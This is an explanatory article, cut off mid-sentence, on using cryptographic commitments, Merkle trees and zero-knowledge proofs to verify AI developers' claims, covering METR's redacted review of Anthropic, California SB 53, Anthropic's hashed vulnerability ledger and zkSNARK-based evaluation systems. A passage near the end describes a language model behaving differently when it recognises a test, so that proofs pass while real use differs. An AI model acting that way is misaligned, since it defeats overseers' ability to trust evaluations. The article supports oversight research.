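# Commit now, reveal later: cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs in AI oversight

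## Secret evidence and the tools for fixing it in place

A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes a secret message without revealing it. The person who made it can later "open" it by revealing the message, which others can check against the published value. An altered message will not match. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Cryptographers developed both ideas in the 1980s. In the past few years, researchers have started to apply them to artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies hold most of the evidence about what their systems can do and have reasons, some of them good, to keep it private.

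Regulators, outside evaluators and parliamentary committees all need some of that evidence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds part of it because some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It therefore lets selected outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

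METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared the following month, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the text. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, which is a problem because readers cannot interpret the missing evidence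 for themselves.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), has the same difficulty. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can read about that disagreement but have little evidence with which to settle it.

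Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White restated METR's main finding, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and said the company broadly agreed with the report. White refused to provide the missing material but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a copy in confidence by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee doing its job.

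*California SB 53* (2025) writes a similar compromise into law. It requires developers of the largest models to publish safety documents, including a report with each new model. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must then describe the character of the redactions and justify them, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which are exempt from public records requests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while empowering government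 bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The developer keeps the original for five years, though it might contain embarrassing information, and the redaction clause does not require the developer to publish anything that ties the original to the public version. An investigator who asks for the original in the fourth year would have to take the developer's word, or find other evidence, that nobody has edited it since publication. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith), but that rule is easier to enforce if everyone agrees on what the original contained. The clause also covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with that section of the act, which may not include an evaluator's own report, such as METR's.

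### Fixing a message without showing it

A commitment supplies the missing tie. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the standard definition, which in slightly simplified notation is

com = Commit(m; r)

Here m is the message, r is a number drawn uniformly at random, and com is the commitment. The scheme must be *hiding*, meaning that com reveals nothing about m, and *binding*, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages.

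A developer draws r, computes com and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date, keeping m and r private. To open the commitment, the developer gives m and r to a checker, who runs Commit on them. If the result matches the published value, m is the message the developer fixed on the day of publication. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that this lets someone show that they knew something before an event, or that what they wrote did not depend on later information. They also describe a use close to the California problem, in which a company publishes a commitment to facts about its model, such as the set of training data, and later opens it to a regulator without having to make the contents public.

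The most familiar type of commitment uses a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any file into 256 bits, whether the file holds one word or all the weights (learned numbers) of a large model. Changing a single character produces a fingerprint with no visible relation to the old one. Some files must share a fingerprint, because there are more possible files than fingerprints. The commitment is binding because nobody can feasibly find two files that match.

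Without the random number r, anyone who guesses the committed message can confirm the guess by hashing it. Suppose a company commits to whether its model passed a safety test by publishing only the hash of "yes" or "no". Any reader can hash both words and see which one matches. This works even when the hash function is sound, because there are so few possible messages. A test score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place is no safer, since a reader can try all 1,001 possible values. Even a long report can be uncovered this way if the reader already knows everything in it except one figure.

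The company hashes the word together with a random value r. If r is 256 bits long, a reader testing the guess "yes" has to try it with about 10^77 possible values of r, which no computer can do. Until it opens the commitment, the company has to guard r as carefully as the message. If it loses r, it can't open the commitment.

No scheme can guarantee both properties against unlimited computing power. Suppose com hid the message even from a reader with unlimited computing power. Then every other message would need some value of r that produced the same com, since otherwise the reader could rule that message out. A committer with unlimited computing power could find that value and open the commitment to the other message. At least one of the two properties therefore has to depend on a problem that is too hard for anyone to solve at present.

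### Many records under one value

A training log can contain millions of entries, and its owner may be willing to show one but not the rest. The owner can do this with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value, the root, commits to many records while letting the owner open each one separately.

Take four records, A, B, C and D, which might be four days of a log, and write H for the hash function:

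- The developer hashes each record, giving H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D).
- It hashes these in pairs. Call the results AB = H(H(A), H(B)) and CD = H(H(C), H(D)).
- It hashes the pair of results to get the root, H(AB, CD), and publishes only that.

To open record C, the developer shows the checker C, H(D) and AB. The checker hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get a root. If this matches the published root, C was the third record when the developer made the commitment, and the checker has confirmed this without seeing A, B or D.

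But the checker has seen H(D), so if D is a short record, the yes-or-no problem recurs. The developer therefore mixes a separate random value into each record before hashing it, and reveals that value only for the records it opens.

The method scales well because each added level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Opening one record out of four takes two extra hashes, and opening one out of a million takes twenty. At 32 bytes each, those twenty hashes total 640 bytes, however large the records are.

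### Proving a statement about secret data

Opening even one record means that somebody reads it. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover makes a claim about its secret data, and a verifier checks the claim without reading the data. Three properties define such a proof. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts the claim if it is true and both sides follow the procedure. *Soundness* means that the verifier almost never accepts a false claim. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

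A classroom example shows how all three properties can hold together. A colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and the prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier puts them behind her back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who can see the difference gets it right every time. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ, but she has not learned what colour either ball is.

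The verifier also cannot use a recording of the session to convince anyone else, because a third person may suspect that she and the prover agreed on the answers beforehand. This is inconvenient for oversight, since many people may want to check the same claim. Balan and colleagues note that a non-interactive proof, which the prover can produce without any input from the verifier, suits such cases. A zkSNARK is a short, non-interactive zero-knowledge proof that the prover can publish once for anyone to check.

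Luck and colleagues illustrate how this applies to AI with an insurance company that uses a model to help approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to check the model's accuracy on a dataset the auditor chooses, but the company does not want to reveal the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can show that the model reaches, say, 90% accuracy on that dataset without showing the auditor the weights.

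The commitment ties the proof to a particular model. The company has to prove that it knows a set of weights that both matches the published commitment and reaches 90%. Proving only that some set of weights reaches 90% would be almost worthless, since nobody doubted it. When a customer submits a claim, the company can use the same commitment to prove that its answer came from the committed model. This stops the company from passing the audit with one model and serving customers with another, but only for answers that come with such a proof.

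Proving that secret data exists does not prove that the prover knows it. Balan and colleagues observe that anyone can prove that two 257-bit inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint exist, even without finding a pair, because there are more inputs of that length than fingerprints. Luck and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger condition, *knowledge soundness*, which means that if the verifier accepts, the prover must possess secret data that makes the statement true.

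In many practical systems, soundness holds only against a prover with limited computing power. Strictly, cryptographers call these systems *arguments*, although most people, including Balan and colleagues, call them "proofs" too. Some systems also need a trusted third party, or a joint procedure among several parties, to generate public data at the start, and the security of everything afterwards depends on that data.

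### Everything, a sample or nothing

Once a commitment is public, its owner can open all of it, open a random sample to a checker, or prove a statement about it without opening anything.

Opening everything is simplest and leaves the least room for argument, but it gives the secret to whoever receives the file, and Anthropic has so far declined to do that for Byrne's committee. Waiting may help, because training details that would be valuable to a competitor today are likely to be worth much less in three years. A commitment made now would let a later reader check that the file had not changed since.

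A zero-knowledge proof keeps all the evidence secret, but it usually takes a great deal of computing to produce, and it establishes only the statement the prover chose. That is enough for some questions, but not for the one in the METR case, because nobody can express "AI has roughly doubled the pace of research here" as a precise condition on a file. A proof could establish that a published figure follows from committed logs by a stated formula, but people would still have to judge whether the formula is right and what the figure means. METR found that the evidence supported several interpretations.

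Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She concludes that the evidence itself should be open, because the field cannot develop safety standards based on opaque judgment. If she is right about the state of the science, cryptography can help with narrow factual questions (which model, which data, what score) well before it can help determine whether a system is safe.

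Sampling lies between full opening and proof, and its strength is easy to calculate. Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the checker opens k of them at random. Each draw misses the false records with probability 1 − f, so all k draws miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of records that are false | Records opened | Chance of finding at least one |
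|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 96% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| One in a million | 300 | 0.03% |

The formula does not include the size of the log, so three hundred checks work as well for a billion entries as for a hundred thousand, provided that 1% of the entries are false in both. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of entries that are false. Sampling can therefore detect widespread falsification with few checks, but it is nearly useless against a single false entry. If exactly one record in a million is false, a checker who never draws the same record twice has to open 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, which exposes most of what the log was meant to keep secret. In AI oversight, the single false entry may well be the one that matters, such as the record of a serious incident or of a training run that broke a rule.

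The formula also assumes that the developer makes the commitment before anyone picks the sample, that the developer cannot predict or influence the choice, and that the checker recognises a false record on seeing it. The last condition is hard to meet because a false log entry can look exactly like a true one. If 1% of records are false and a checker recognises only one in ten of the false records sampled, 300 checks will catch at least one 26% of the time instead of 95%.

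### Fixed data can still be false

A commitment fixes data in place but does not guarantee that they are true or complete. A developer can commit to an invented training log, and the opening will still verify, because it shows only that the log is the same one the developer committed to. The date on the commitment is evidence that the log existed by that day, but the developer could have written it the night before. A Merkle root covers only the records put into the tree, so sampling from the tree cannot reveal a record that the developer left out.

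Zero-knowledge proofs have the same problem. A valid proof can show that a committed log contains no training run above some limit, but it can't show that the log matches what the machines did. Evidence for that has to come from outside the mathematics. It might come from a secure enclave (a sealed area of a chip that runs code its owner cannot inspect and signs a statement of what it ran) or a network tap (a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a data-centre cable).

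Even without such evidence, a commitment to a false record has some value. If a whistleblower or a leaked document later contradicts the record, the developer cannot pass off a revised version as the original. That could matter a good deal under a law like SB 53, which penalises materially false statements, but only if the contradiction comes to light.

All of this also assumes that the cryptography is secure. If binding failed, a developer might be able to open an old commitment to a different message, so a matching value would no longer prove that the message was the original one. If hiding failed, anyone who had saved the published value might recover the secret, and a developer cannot take back a value it published years ago. If the soundness of a proof system failed, verifiers could accept proofs of false statements.

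Two publications in 2026 bear on these assumptions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks, found with an AI model, on the digital signature scheme HAWK and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public, and they do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards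 by the first half of 2027.

The statement named no algorithm and the companies are withholding their methods, so nobody outside the small group that knows the details can tell whether the findings affect any particular commitment scheme or proof system. The assurance about NIST's standards does not settle the question for zero-knowledge proofs, for which Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard in 2025.

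## Anthropic's public ledger of hashed software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted it to selected partners. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Almost none had been fixed yet. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published hashes of some of the documents containing them and promised to reveal those documents later.

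Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the technical account in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They described a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched and only outlined others, conceding that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves to account, they published fifteen hashes, seven of written reports and eight of programs that demonstrate a flaw, using SHA-3-224, which belongs to a newer family of hash functions than SHA-256. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. They warned in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty."

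In a copy of the post saved on 17 July, none of the fifteen hashed documents had been revealed. That was within the promised limit for any flaw reported after early March. Even if all fifteen match their hashes when revealed, they won't be enough to support a claim about thousands of flaws.

Nobody can work out the model's error rate from the hashes, because the files are closed and Anthropic chose which ones to include. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes." They asked how often the model raised false alarms, because skilled people would still have to sort through its output if it also reported thousands of non-existent flaws. Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, which Schneier and Lie called impressive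 but incomplete. A harsher post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, complained that the 244-page document Anthropic released with the model contained no count of newly discovered flaws, no list of public identifiers and no false-alarm rate.

### From a bare hash to a published finding

On 22 May Anthropic launched a public dashboard with a much longer list of hashes, which it calls the disclosure ledger. Each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of the details of one finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into the hash:

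- the finding's identifier, title and type, and the times of its creation and discovery;
- the project, the exact version of its code and the location of the flaw;
- the severity ratings given by Claude and by an outside security firm;
- the description, technical details and steps for reproducing the flaw;
- a SHA-256 hash of the program that demonstrates it.

Anthropic writes all this into a text file with a fixed layout and enters anything still unknown as "null". The listed contents include no random number, which would protect a short message from guessing, but here a reader would have to guess a whole technical report word for word. Because the file holds only a hash of the demonstration program, Anthropic can reveal the report without releasing the program, and anyone who obtains the program later can check it against the hash.

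Anthropic publishes each entry in stages. Before it tells the maintainer about a flaw, it shows only the hash and a commitment date. After sending the report, it adds the entry's status, the date of discovery and the severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic reveals the project, the type of flaw and an identifier that links to a "finding card". The card includes the original text file, which readers can download and check against the ledger.

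The disclosure window is the time a maintainer has to fix the flaw in private. For reports sent before 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 90 days, but it allows extensions and generally waits 45 days after a patch before giving full technical details. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the window to 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest.

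Anthropic never reveals the details behind some entries. It marks a commitment "withdrawn" if, for example, it retracts the finding, learns that the issue was already known, or edits the details, which produces a new hash and a new entry. It marks a commitment "duplicate" if the flaw matches another of its own findings. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, so outsiders can count these entries. But if Anthropic withdraws a commitment before revealing the details, outsiders see only the hash and the date, and have to take the company's word for what was wrong with the finding.

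### The count in November

The table compares the dashboard's first figures, preserved in a copy of the text Anthropic (2026) published in May, with the figures Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
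| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May figures cover Mythos Preview alone, while the November figures include other Claude models, so some of the growth comes from models other than the one in the April claim. By November the flaws also had 733 identifiers: 230 records in CVE, the standard catalogue of known software flaws, and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. One flaw can have both, and many of the identifiers are not yet public.

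On this dashboard, "disclosed" means that Anthropic has told the maintainer, not the public, as Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* the day after the launch. Far fewer entries are open to the public, and Anthropic gives no total for them. The best outside count comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. After an update in late August, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 entries, including 202 marked as fixed across 113 projects. Anthropic names a project only when it opens the entry, so those 202 were presumably open. By 2 November, the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries. The public lists of CVE records and GitHub advisories on that date covered about 98 distinct findings, but an opened finding need not have a public advisory. Anthropic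 had probably opened at least 200 entries by then, or about 3% of the ledger.

Garrity also found mismatched figures. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202 as fixed, and one list had 70 CVE records while another had 82. The usual wait after a patch could explain much of the first gap, since a flaw can be patched while its entry is still closed. The difference between the two CVE lists is harder to explain because those records are public.

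The November update lowered three of October's totals, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers. Anthropic explained that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, and that it had also stopped counting some withdrawn ones. Outsiders could not have caught the duplicates, because two write-ups of the same flaw produce two hashes with no visible connection. The number of entries in the ledger is therefore only an upper limit on the number of distinct flaws.

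### How old is a commitment?

Each entry has a "Date committed". In May, Anthropic wrote that the hashes allowed a finding's "existence and commitment date" to "be proved" without revealing its content. By November it had replaced this with the weaker and more accurate statement that the date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than when anyone computed the hash or listed it on the page.

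A hash proves that a text existed by a given date only if someone outside the company had seen the hash by then. Anthropic promised in an early description in its *Disclosure ledger* to publish each hash "immediately" once an outside firm had validated the finding. According to Garrity, however, Anthropic did not update the ledger between its launch on 22 May and late August. An entry dated June could not have appeared before the late August update, so an outsider can confirm only that its text existed by then. Garrity adds that the dates given for when entries were opened are also unreliable, because they don't match the days the details appeared.

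Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, described the dashboard in a message to a public mailing list on 23 May, reporting that the list of identifiers had as many as 1,611 entries. His message is good outside evidence of the ledger's size that day, but it doesn't reproduce the hashes, so it can't show that a particular one was there. Anthropic also publishes a single hash of the data behind each dated version of the dashboard. Anyone who saved that hash elsewhere at the time could later use it to detect a change to the data. Without an outside copy, the hash is only as trustworthy as the rest of Anthropic's page.

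Maintainers are another source of dates. By November they had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, and they should have a dated message describing each flaw. Public advisories are also dated, usually by somebody other than Anthropic. Both can show that a flaw was known by a certain day, which is often what people want to know, but neither shows when Anthropic made the commitment.

The ledger did not exist until 22 May, so no entry in it can prove that Anthropic knew about a particular flaw on 7 April. Only the fifteen original hashes could do that. Opening a ledger entry for the same flaw would not open the April hash, because Anthropic used a different hash function on a different document.

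### Real, severe and new

Once an entry is open and the hashes match, a reader knows that the text existed by the day someone outside first saw the hash, and that Anthropic has not rewritten it since. Claude's severity rating is in the committed file, so Anthropic can't quietly lower it after a maintainer disagrees. If the outside firm later changes its own rating, the card shows both the old and new values.

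A matching hash does not show that the flaw is real, but a reader can check by following the report's steps on the stated version of the code or by looking at what the maintainer did. The 629 patches are better evidence than the hashes that the flaws are real, because maintainers had to decide that their code needed changing. The 94.2% confirmation rate is weaker evidence, because Anthropic engaged the firms, gave priority to the findings that looked most serious, and counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that outside check. Garrity cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project. Of five Mythos findings in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings in one heavily examined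 program are too few to overturn the firms' figure, but they show how different the results can look to a maintainer.

Severity ratings on the ledger depend heavily on who assigns them. Among 1,868 findings that outside firms had reviewed, the firms gave the same rating as Claude 88% of the time. But of the 302 findings Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%, and rated most of the others high. Maintainers were more sceptical than the firms. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says this is because maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude has not seen. That is plausible, but those rules reflect how people actually use the software, which suggests that the maintainer's rating is often the better guide to the danger.

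A hash also does not show that a flaw was new. Garrity found 18 opened entries for flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier review, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), mentioned an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic may have discovered some of these flaws independently and then taken too long to report them.

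The critics' complaint is therefore somewhat weaker than it was in April. Hundreds of patches exist, and by November the firms had rated about 1,400 of the reviewed findings high or critical, so it is now hard to argue that the model's discoveries were mostly imaginary. But the original claim was that one model had found thousands of flaws by a particular date, and the public evidence still doesn't settle that. The general rise in reported flaws doesn't settle it either, since Epoch AI, a research group, attributes that rise only partly to easier discovery.

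The opened entries are also a poor guide to the closed ones because they weren't chosen at random. A random 202 of August's 2,736 entries would have had an 87% chance of including at least one bad entry if 1% of the ledger was bad. The 202 that were opened were largely flaws that maintainers had already fixed, which probably favours real flaws in well-run projects. False alarms are more likely to be among the withdrawn entries, and Garrity counted 245 of those, more than the number fixed.

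Deadlines could correct much of this bias if Anthropic keeps to them. In June, Garrity found ten unopened entries past the 90-day limit and another 168 due to reach it within a month. Anthropic then did not update the ledger until late August. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), says Anthropic is giving maintainers 30 more days to fix overdue flaws of high or critical severity and will start publishing the unfixed ones on 1 January 2027. Anthropic will open those entries because the deadline has passed, whether or not a maintainer agreed that there was something to fix.

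## Proving a test score while the weights stay secret

Anthropic can open a ledger entry once a maintainer has fixed the flaw. A developer cannot reveal a model's weights in the same way, because they stay valuable for as long as people use the model. Yet many of the claims that matter in oversight are about what those weights do, for example that a model answers 90% of a test correctly or makes no more errors about women than about men. Outsiders can sometimes check these claims by putting the same questions to the public service. That can be expensive, and it is impossible for a model with no public access, such as one a company uses internally to screen job applicants.

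*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could prove a model's test score without releasing its weights. The method produces a "verifiable evaluation attestation", a bundle of zero-knowledge proofs that a model with fixed weights achieved a stated result on a given dataset. Earlier papers had mentioned the idea in passing, but this was the first working system that handled many kinds of model.

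The system guards against developers who invent a score or who test one model and serve another. South and colleagues compare switching models to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars behave differently during emissions tests. An AI company might train a model to be safe and unbiased even though this lowers its performance, publish the safety results, and then give customers the version without that training.

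### From weights to a score

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of simple arithmetic steps that reproduces the model's calculation. A setup program turns the circuit into a large proving key, which the developer uses to make proofs, and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The developer commits to the weights W by publishing their hash, H(W).
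3. It runs the model in the usual way on every input x in a public test set and records each output y.
4. For each pair, it produces a zkSNARK showing that weights with the hash H(W) turn x into y.
5. It combines the proofs into a claim about the whole test, such as the share of correct answers.

The hash needs no random number, because nobody could guess the weights of a closed model. The proofs reveal the model's general architecture. They apply to a slightly rounded copy of the model, since the circuit works in whole numbers.

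The developer can publish all the proofs, which lets anyone count the correct answers and use the outputs to investigate questions the developer never considered. For example, a face-recognition model with good overall accuracy may do much worse on women or on people with darker skin, and the individual outputs would show it. But a competitor could use those outputs to train a copy of the model. To avoid this, the developer can make one further proof that checks all the others, compares the outputs with the correct answers and reveals only the final score. The developer can prove a fairness claim the same way, by having the further proof compare error rates between groups.

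Later, a customer who doubts a reply can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produce that reply from that question. The provider can send the reply immediately and make the proof afterwards. A successful proof shows only that the committed model could have given the reply, so a challenge won't expose a switch to a cheaper model if both models give the same answer to that question. By the sampling formula given earlier, it would take about 300 random challenges to have a 95% chance of catching a provider that sent 1% of customers wrong answers from a substitute model.

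### Forty-six minutes for one word

South and colleagues tried the system on models ranging from a simple regression to a small language model. The table lists the resources needed to prove a single output.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 s | 26 KB | 276 MB |
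| Multi-layer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (the decoder of a VAE) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

Checking a proof took less than three seconds in every case, so the developer does almost all the work by generating it. Proving time depends more on how much arithmetic the model does than on how many parameters it has. The image generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT, but the proof for nanoGPT took about twenty times as long to generate.

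These were small models: the smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 language model whose design nanoGPT copies, has about 500 times as many parameters as the nanoGPT model tested. Even so, proving one token (a word or part of a word) from nanoGPT took 46 minutes. At that rate, one machine would need 32 days to prove the answers to a thousand multiple-choice questions, at one token each, and eight days to prove a single 250-token reply. A developer could split the work across many machines, because the model can generate the whole reply first and each token then has its own proof, but every machine would need enough memory for the proving key. South and colleagues called their system "still extremely slow" and said that its limits ruled out the most advanced models.

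Some test scores are also harder to prove than others. In a multiple-choice test, the proof only has to compare the output with the right letter. In a programming test, somebody has to run the code the model wrote to see whether it works. A developer willing to publish that code can let others run it, but one that wants to keep it private also has to prove that it ran the code correctly.

In October 2025, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues presented ZKMLOps, a framework for running such audits in practice, in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. The framework stores the models, data and keys, calls existing proof software and keeps track of each audit. They developed it around a case study in financial risk modelling, working out what a firm would have to commit to, what it would have to prove and what evidence its auditor would need. For example, the firm could prove that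 an approved model produced a particular result from approved data. The auditor would then decide whether that satisfies the law.

Scaramuzza and colleagues measured how much time the framework adds to proving. They used two proof systems, on models of tabular data and on increasingly large versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million parameters. The added time stayed stable and became negligible as the proofs grew, though the framework does not reduce the computation the proofs themselves require. They also compared full proofs with methods that need less computation, including secure enclaves and spot checks, and concluded that full proofs make most sense for audits on demand rather than for continuously checking everything a model does.

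### Weights first, questions second

Under South and colleagues' procedure, the test set is public, so a developer can train a model specifically to pass it. They acknowledge that the developer could then serve exactly that model, and every proof would be valid. A model with a correctly proven high score could therefore still be bad.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) deals with part of this problem by changing the order of the steps. The auditor first decides what to measure and which values are acceptable, and the developer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them over only after that commitment. The developer then proves what value the committed model attains on them. Because the commitment is binding, the developer can't adjust the weights to suit the texts.

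The name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training", but the proof does not cover how the developer trained the model. It covers one run of the finished model over the auditor's texts, so a long training run costs no more to certify than a short one. The usual measure is the loss:

v = −Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69, and one given a tenth adds 2.30, so a lower total means better prediction. Auditors can also use the loss to check fairness, by comparing it on texts about two groups, or to check whether the model may have memorised a private document, by looking for an unusually low loss on it. For safety, they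 can measure the probability the model assigns to a written refusal after a harmful request.

Proving the loss takes little computation because the model reads a whole text at once. When it writes, it has to run again for every new token, which is what made nanoGPT so slow. But scoring a fixed text limits the safety measure, which shows only that the model assigns a high probability to a given refusal after a given request. A regulator would more often want to know what the model writes when someone rephrases the request or spreads it over a long conversation.

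Liang and colleagues reported proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. Committing to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds, but a developer has to do that only once per model. The proofs were 17 to 20 megabytes and took less than half a second to check. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proving time was 131 seconds.

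The largest of these models has 52,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT, and the reported time for its proof is about a twentieth as long. The comparison favors the newer system, however, because its times are estimates for a complete proof. Liang and colleagues timed individual operations on a graphics processor, using made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and added up the times according to how often each model performs each operation. They estimated part of the total from fitted curves. The estimates also assume that the processor does nothing else. When other users shared it, the same work took up to 70 times as long. Other systems have tried different ways to reduce the computation needed for proofs about large language models.

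Texts chosen late can still make a poor test. Liang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, but raised its loss on the original type of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who chose only biomedical texts would see the improvement and miss the damage. Each set of texts is also a fresh test only once, because the developer has to see the texts to make the proof and can train its next model on them. A model can also pass an audit on one set of texts and fail on fresh data. Liang and colleagues say that nobody should read a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use.

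Neither system helps if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and changed the engine's settings. A language model can do something similar without changing its weights, because the input already differs between a test and a real conversation. The developer could prove the good behaviour in the test and, if challenged, the bad behaviour in use, and both proofs would carry the same hash. The same weights can also give very different replies with different standing instructions or tools, so a score proved without them may reveal little about the product.

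### Public questions, secret answers

The examiner may also want to keep the test secret. If a test is public, its questions and answers are likely to end up in the training data of later models, even if nobody intends it. Keeping the test private prevents this but forces everyone to trust the examiner.

*TRUCE* (2024) describes a way to check that an examiner used the private test it committed to. The examiner publishes a commitment to the test and lets auditors inspect the questions. After testing a model, the examiner proves in zero knowledge that it used the test the auditors saw. If the evaluation runs in a secure enclave, the examiner can open the commitment there instead of producing a proof. In both cases, the public has to rely on the auditors' opinion of questions it cannot read.

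*P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) is a test with public questions and secret answers. A company testing its model proves in zero knowledge that it has a correct answer, and anyone can check the proof. No examiner has to mark the answers, and they never reach the web pages where developers collect training data.

Zhao and colleagues built the test on two kinds of mathematical puzzle. One is Boolean satisfiability, which asks for a way to make a logical formula true. Take the formula

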